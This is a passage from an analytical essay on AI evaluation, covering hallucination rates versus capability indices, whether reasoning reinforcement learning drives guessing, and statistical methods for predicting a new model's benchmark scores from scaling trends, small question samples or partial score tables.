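The Intelligence Index is an equally poor guide to hallucination rates. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score within 3 points of one another, but their hallucination rates range from 11% to 59%. This is despite 5% of the index being the share of missed questions on which the model did *not* hallucinate, and another 10% being accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Carbon's lower hallucination rate raises its index score by 0.05 × (89 − 41) = 2.4 points relative to GPT-6.2 Astra. Without that component, the gap between the two models would be wider, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead even though it guesses more often.

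Model rankings also depend on what such an index includes. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and better work as an agent. A month later, on the new version, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

Models that reason equally well can also differ in how much they know. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, is half reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. Someone who saw only the reasoning scores would have expected the two models to know about the same amount.

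### Whether reasoning RL is the cause

Comparing o3 with o1 doesn't show whether reinforcement learning for reasoning caused o3's hallucinations, because OpenAI used it at large scale to train both models. At most, the comparison suggests that something OpenAI changed between o1 and o3 made o3 answer more often.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the best earlier model, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The new model was right much more often, but it was no more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to admit ignorance when it lacked an answer.

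The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The improvement does not seem to come from greater knowledge. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still among the three most accurate entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not.

OpenAI made a similar change. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it hallucinated more than other leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol later had a hallucination rate of 92%. The rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) noted happened without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% looks like a partial reversal, though some of the 8-point rise could be due to the new set of questions.

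Anthropic's models moved the other way for a time. Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index at its release but had a hallucination rate of 50%, which *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts 14 points above an earlier Opus model. The index alone would have shown steady progress at all three companies.

Several reasoning models also have low hallucination rates. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. In April 2026, reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 had the two lowest rates on the leaderboard, 17% and 22%, according to Artificial Analysis. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't necessarily leave it with a high hallucination rate.

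Reasoning effort might also affect how much a model guesses. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its minimal setting was among the ten most accurate models but still had a high hallucination rate, so long deliberation can't be the whole explanation for its guessing. Extra effort near the top of the range also adds little recall, as GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly at its highest setting and 56% at the next one down. But both settings use the same trained model, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of reasoning RL either.

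Reasoning RL may still push models towards guessing, with some developers then correcting this through other training. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate and the fall from 92% to 51% at OpenAI are both compatible with that. Comparing releases can't show whether this is happening, because developers change the pretraining data, model size and several stages of training at once.

A proper test would start from one model and count its right, wrong and declined answers before and after reasoning RL. It would also help to train two copies of the model on the same problems, one with the usual reward of 1 or 0 and the other with a penalty for wrong answers. If only the first copy began to guess more on factual questions, the scoring would be responsible, not the practice in reasoning.

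## Predicting the scores of a newly released model

The most direct way to test a trend line is to fit it to existing models, predict the scores of later models, and measure the error. Several groups have done this, and two of the most thorough tests seem to contradict each other.

### Predicting from a few shared dimensions

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. (A family is a set of models, such as Llama 2, that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.) Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They therefore described each model *m* by three numbers, S_m, and assumed that

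S_m ≈ θ_f × log C_m + ν_f

logit(E_m) ≈ β·S_m + α

Here C_m is the model's pretraining compute, E_m is its error rate on some harder task, and β·S_m is a weighted sum of the three numbers. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, but β and α are the same for all of them.

If a developer finds a more efficient way to use compute, θ_f changes, but this doesn't affect the prediction, because an evaluator can calculate S_m from the new model's own benchmark scores and needs only the second equation. The prediction fails if a new family has a different relation between S_m and the harder task. It therefore depends on the same exchangeability condition as before, with three proxies instead of one.

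To check the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models with no more pretraining compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. On some of the tasks, earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability as models grew. The three numbers predicted these jumps much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also used models that scored more than 10 points lower than GPT-4 and Claude 2 to predict how well those two would do as agents. These predictions were also accurate, but they covered only two models.

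Ruan and colleagues ran the best check. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, and nobody could have adjusted the equations to suit the new models because they were already published. However, the 20 models came out before OpenAI's o1, so they provide no evidence about models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

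### Limits fitted on earlier releases

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to predict the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of finished models with that compute do not exceed. This limit follows an S-shaped curve:

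limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log C)

As in the arena's rating formula, σ runs from 0 to 1, so the limit rises from y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. They grouped the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They then fitted the curve to the models from one period and counted how many from the next scored at or below it.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A limit that was far too high would also have passed this test, because the share can't exceed 100%. But a second measure, which penalises limits that are too high or too low, was also stable. Taking compute into account helped only moderately. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was 2.2 points from its target with the curve and 3.6 points with a flat limit that ignored compute.

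The limit rose on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. More new models than expected exceeded the earlier limit, most clearly in the three months after June 2024. DeepSeek had not yet released R1, so reasoning RL is unlikely to explain that early shift. Developers may have added more competition mathematics to ordinary training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old limits still held for most tasks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that the limit rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models in their data. The MMLU-Pro limit for a given amount of compute was stable, so much of the rise on that benchmark may come from training newer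 models of the same size on more text.

These limits are useful for planning but are little help in predicting a particular model's score, which may fall anywhere below them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training could raise the limits. Evaluators would discover this only when too many new models exceeded the old ones.

The same researchers also used a trend line to look for contamination. They predicted scores on the 2025 AIME from scores on MATH-500 with

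logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × R

where R is 1 for models released after the AIME problems became public and 0 for the others. The coefficient γ is how far the later models lie above the earlier models' line, on the logit scale. If the later models had trained on the problems, γ should be positive. With 90 models, it was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so some contamination is still possible. An evaluator could set R to 1 for models with any new kind of training to test whether they belong on the old line.

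### Fifty questions per new model

Evaluators can also predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. They gave each method the earlier models' results on every question, but a new model's results on only 50.

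The simplest method picks 50 questions at random and reports the share that the new model got right. A slightly more complex method also picks 50 at random, but predicts the full score from the results on those questions, using a regression fitted to the earlier models. Other methods choose the questions more carefully, or estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, as in item response theory. GP-IRT, the best of the previously published methods when the models were similar, does both.

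In one test, a random three-quarters of the models served as the earlier ones and the rest as the new ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weaker half and the new models were the top 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
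| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression was clearly better than the plain average when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but its error was about three times the average's when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones.

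The plain average isn't biased by differences between the new model and earlier ones, because it uses only the new model's answers to randomly chosen questions. For a model with a true accuracy *p*, the average of *n* answers has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points and the average absolute error is about 4.9 points, whatever kind of model it is.

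A simplified example shows why the regression can help with similar models and fail with stronger ones. Suppose the earlier models' true accuracies have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and a score on 50 questions has a standard error of 7. Most of the variation in these sample scores is then noise, so a regression learns to trust them only partly. Its slope is 25/(25 + 49), or 0.34, and it predicts

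full score = 50 + 0.34 × (sample score − 50)

For another model from the same population, the regression reduces the standard error from 7 points to about 4. But a new model with a true accuracy of 75% would have a sample score of about 75%, and the regression would predict 58.5%. It attributes most of the new model's real advantage to luck, because luck would have accounted for most of an advantage that large among the earlier models.

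Using more questions reduces noise but doesn't reliably correct this kind of bias. For the stronger models, increasing the number of questions from 50 to 200 cut the plain average's error by more than half, but the regression's predictions were still off by 11.1 points.

### Correcting a prediction with the model's own answers

AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, is an older statistical method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted to this problem. It uses the earlier models only to judge whether the 50 questions happened to be easy or hard. For each new model, it fits a regression on that model's 50 answers, which predicts whether the model will get a question right from which earlier models did. It then applies the regression to every question in the benchmark. The estimate can be written as

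estimate = A + (P_all − P_sample)

where A is the new model's actual accuracy on the 50 questions, P_sample is its predicted accuracy on the same questions, and P_all is its predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark.

For example, suppose a new model gets 70% of the sample right, and the regression predicts 71% on the sample and 65% on the whole benchmark. The sample is apparently 6 points easier than the whole benchmark, so the model's estimated benchmark score is 64%. If the regression underestimated the new model by 10 points on every question, it would predict 61% and 55%, and the estimate would still be 64%. If the regression had no predictive value, its correction would be close to zero, and the estimate would be roughly the model's plain average on the sample.

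How much AIPW helps depends on the correlation ρ between the regression's predictions and the model's actual results on individual questions. If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW removes at most about ρ² of the plain average's variance. A ρ of 0.5 would remove 25% of the variance and reduce the typical error by 13%, which is about the reduction for the stronger models. For similar models, the typical error fell by 30%, which would need a ρ of about 0.7.

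AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even when the new models were stronger, but asking more questions would have helped more. In that test, the plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Among similar models, however, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's averages show a lower error for the regression with 50 questions (2.9) than for the plain average with 100 (3.3), which contradicts their statement that doubling the sample beats every method even in that case.

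### Similarity to known models

A new model can be unlike the earlier ones even if its accuracy is ordinary. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured the similarity of two models by how often they succeed and fail on the same questions, allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. If they agree on 84% of questions, halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, including AIPW, errors tended to be larger for new models with a lower average similarity to the earlier ones. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 pictures was more accurate overall than the plain average of 100, but less accurate for the models least like the earlier ones.

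Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, compare a new model's answers with stored answers from earlier models, and predict its score from the scores of models that answer similarly. They tested the method by leaving out the new model's entire family. Using a single question from MedQA, a medical exam, the method predicted the full score with an average error of 11.7 points. That is far less than the 42.9-point error from using the new model's score on that one question, but only slightly less than the 13.1-point error from guessing the other models' average score without asking anything.

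With 64 questions, their method was slightly better than the plain score on MedQA (an error of 3.9 points against 4.3) but worse on MATH (7.0 against 3.9). They prove that the method needs fewer questions than a plain score if there are enough earlier models. The proof assumes that, with enough earlier models, at least one will be close to any new model, which may not be true of a new kind of model.

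### Filling in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, report much better results with whole benchmarks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, and their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest. It converts percentages to logits, rescales each benchmark, and predicts

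score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The offsets reflect how well the model usually does and how high scores on the benchmark usually are. The last term uses two numbers for the model (u₁ and u₂) and two for the benchmark (v₁ and v₂), which allow a model to be relatively better at, say, coding than mathematics. A program chooses these numbers to fit the known scores, with a penalty that keeps them small.

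When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. When at least one of two models' scores on the same benchmark was predicted, BenchPress ranked the models correctly 84% of the time, or 92% when their true scores were at least 5 points apart. It also beat simple averages on two independently collected tables.

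Hiding scores at random lets the method learn from models released after the one it is predicting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. They predicted each model's scores using only the scores of models released before it, plus a few of its own chosen at random. The median error was 9.2 points when they used one of the model's own scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

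The later figures understate the error because they count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for instance, had 21 known scores. With ten revealed, the list of errors has ten zeros and 11 real errors, so the median is the smallest real error. The reported error for this model was 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 known scores, so ten zeros made little difference, and its reported error was 5.7 points.

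Grouping the 27 models by their number of known scores shows the size of the effect. Each figure is the median of the errors reported for the models in that group:

| Known scores per model | Models | Error with 1 revealed | Error with 5 revealed | Error with 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–28 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 43–79 | 9 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

With one revealed score, the three groups are about equally hard to predict. With ten, the error appears to be three times as large for the models with the most known scores, where the zeros matter least. It would be fairer to say that five to ten scores from a new model are enough to predict its other published scores to within roughly 4 to 6 points half the time.

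The result also applies only to published scores. Developers may be more likely to report benchmarks on which a model does about as well as expected or better. Unpublished scores could therefore be harder to predict, and they are the ones for which an evaluator would want to use BenchPress.

### Which models are hard to predict

The error also varies widely between models, which the median doesn't show. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the error for the hardest model was about 40 times as large as for the easiest. A model's scores were easier to predict if many of them were known, if they were high, or if the table contained another model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with them. Removing these close matches made predictions worse, but removing all the other models from the same developer had no clear effect, so a similar pattern of scores seems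 to matter more than a shared developer.

Reasoning models were easier to predict than others, but the table contained 51 of them and only 31 models labelled as non-reasoning, so a typical reasoning model had many others to resemble. The result shows that reasoning models can be predicted from one another once there are enough of them. An evaluator facing the first few would not have had that advantage, so the result does not rule out the worry that reasoning RL breaks old relations between scores.

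DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to that situation, since o1 was the only large reasoning model among the 23 earlier models available for predicting it. R1's errors were 12.0, 7.2 and 3.7 points when one, five and ten of its scores were known. The first two are clearly above the medians for models with a similar number of known scores, and the third equals the median. R1 was harder to predict than usual, but knowing a few of its scores removed most of the disadvantage. The test did not include o1, which had no large reasoning model before it.

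Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model that has no close neighbour in the table. Two models with similar known scores may also differ widely on the unknown ones. Most of the known scores come from mathematics, coding, work as an agent, and general knowledge, and only five of the 133 benchmarks measure hallucination or factual accuracy. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon would look similar on general capability, even though their hallucination rates are very different.

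The same is true of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of the 133 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with another benchmark, but some of these correlations rest on only five models. Across five leading models, GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, had a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a web search test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this does not mean one predicts the other. The hardest benchmark to match was a set of safety tests, whose strongest correlation with any other benchmark was 0.62. This fits the poor agreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety scores.

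### Why one test failed and the other succeeded

Part of the contradiction arises because the predictions are judged against different baselines. When a new model has answered 50 random questions from a benchmark, the evaluator already has an unbiased estimate of its score, with an average error of about 4.6 points, so a prediction method needs a smaller error than that. BenchPress predicts scores on benchmarks where the new model has answered no questions, so the alternative is something like the benchmark's average score, with an error of about 10 points. A typical error of 5 points would therefore be slightly worse than the baseline in the first setting but much better in the second.

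An evaluator should probably run 50 random questions from the benchmark if doing so takes few resources. The resulting estimate will be about as accurate as BenchPress with five other scores, and its accuracy won't depend on the kind of model. BenchPress is more useful when running even a small part of the benchmark takes a lot of resources, or when there are a hundred benchmarks to cover. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats predicting from a few questions and filling in missing scores as one problem and proposes a single method for both.

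The two tests also differ in how far ahead the new models were. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt fitted their methods to the weaker half of the models, left out the next fifth, and predicted the top 30%. This creates a gap in ability between every earlier model and every new one. They argue that this split reflects how developers use benchmarks, because a new model is usually meant to improve on the old ones. But most releases are only a little better than the best earlier models, and many are not better at all. Grok 4, for example, came out a few months after o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested predictions for ordinary releases like these.

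BenchPress also does worse when the gap in release dates is larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, once from the oldest third and once from the middle third. Predictions from the middle third were significantly better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also accept that the method of Ruan and colleagues is better suited to predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones alone, even though it did worse than BenchPress on their incomplete table.

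*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) varied this distance in smaller steps. It predicted the abilities of models from early 2026 by comparing their answers in pairs with those of older reference models. On science questions, the error was 0.25 (on the paper's own scale) with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. The error also grew when the models to be predicted were older than the reference models, so distance makes predictions worse even when the predicted models are not more capable.

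The results are compatible, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, because both teams found that predictions are good for models that resemble known ones and poor for models that don't. The tests differ mainly in how many unfamiliar models they contain. A low median error across ordinary releases is good evidence that predictions will be accurate for the next ordinary release, but weak evidence that they will be accurate for the first model from a new training method.

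### Prediction intervals and what they assume

Since some predictions are much better than others, Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each one an interval. They use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors of earlier predictions. A small neural network first estimates the risk *r* of each prediction, meaning how large its error is likely to be. The network looks at how much several prediction methods disagree about the score, and at how many known scores and similar models support it. The researchers then hide some known scores, divide each actual error by its *r*, and find the value *q* that 90% of these ratios do not exceed. The interval is

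prediction ± *q* × *r*

If *q* is 3 and the network estimates a risk of 4 points, the interval is plus or minus 12 points.

The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 75 has an interval of roughly 61 to 89. That is too wide to choose between two leading models but may be narrow enough to rule out a weak one. Keeping only the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk reduces the median error from 4.6 points to 1.8, so the network's risk estimates can be used to identify many of the safer predictions.

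The intervals don't assume a bell curve, but they do assume that the new score is exchangeable with the hidden scores used to set *q*, meaning that its ratio of error to estimated risk is as likely to be large as theirs. The hidden scores came from models already in the table, often alongside later models of the same kind, which a newly released model doesn't have. The network can widen the interval when there are few similar models, but it can't adjust for a difference that doesn't appear in the known scores.

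Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all predictions. If every model had the same number of scores, the intervals could contain 92% of the scores for 80 of the models and only 50% for the other four, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Those four could be the unusual models that an evaluator most needs to know about.

Once several models of a new kind exist, evaluators can check the intervals by running one benchmark on each model and counting the scores that fall outside their intervals. With ten models and 90% intervals, about one score should fall outside. If the models are independent, four or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time, which would be good evidence that the new models don't belong to the old population.
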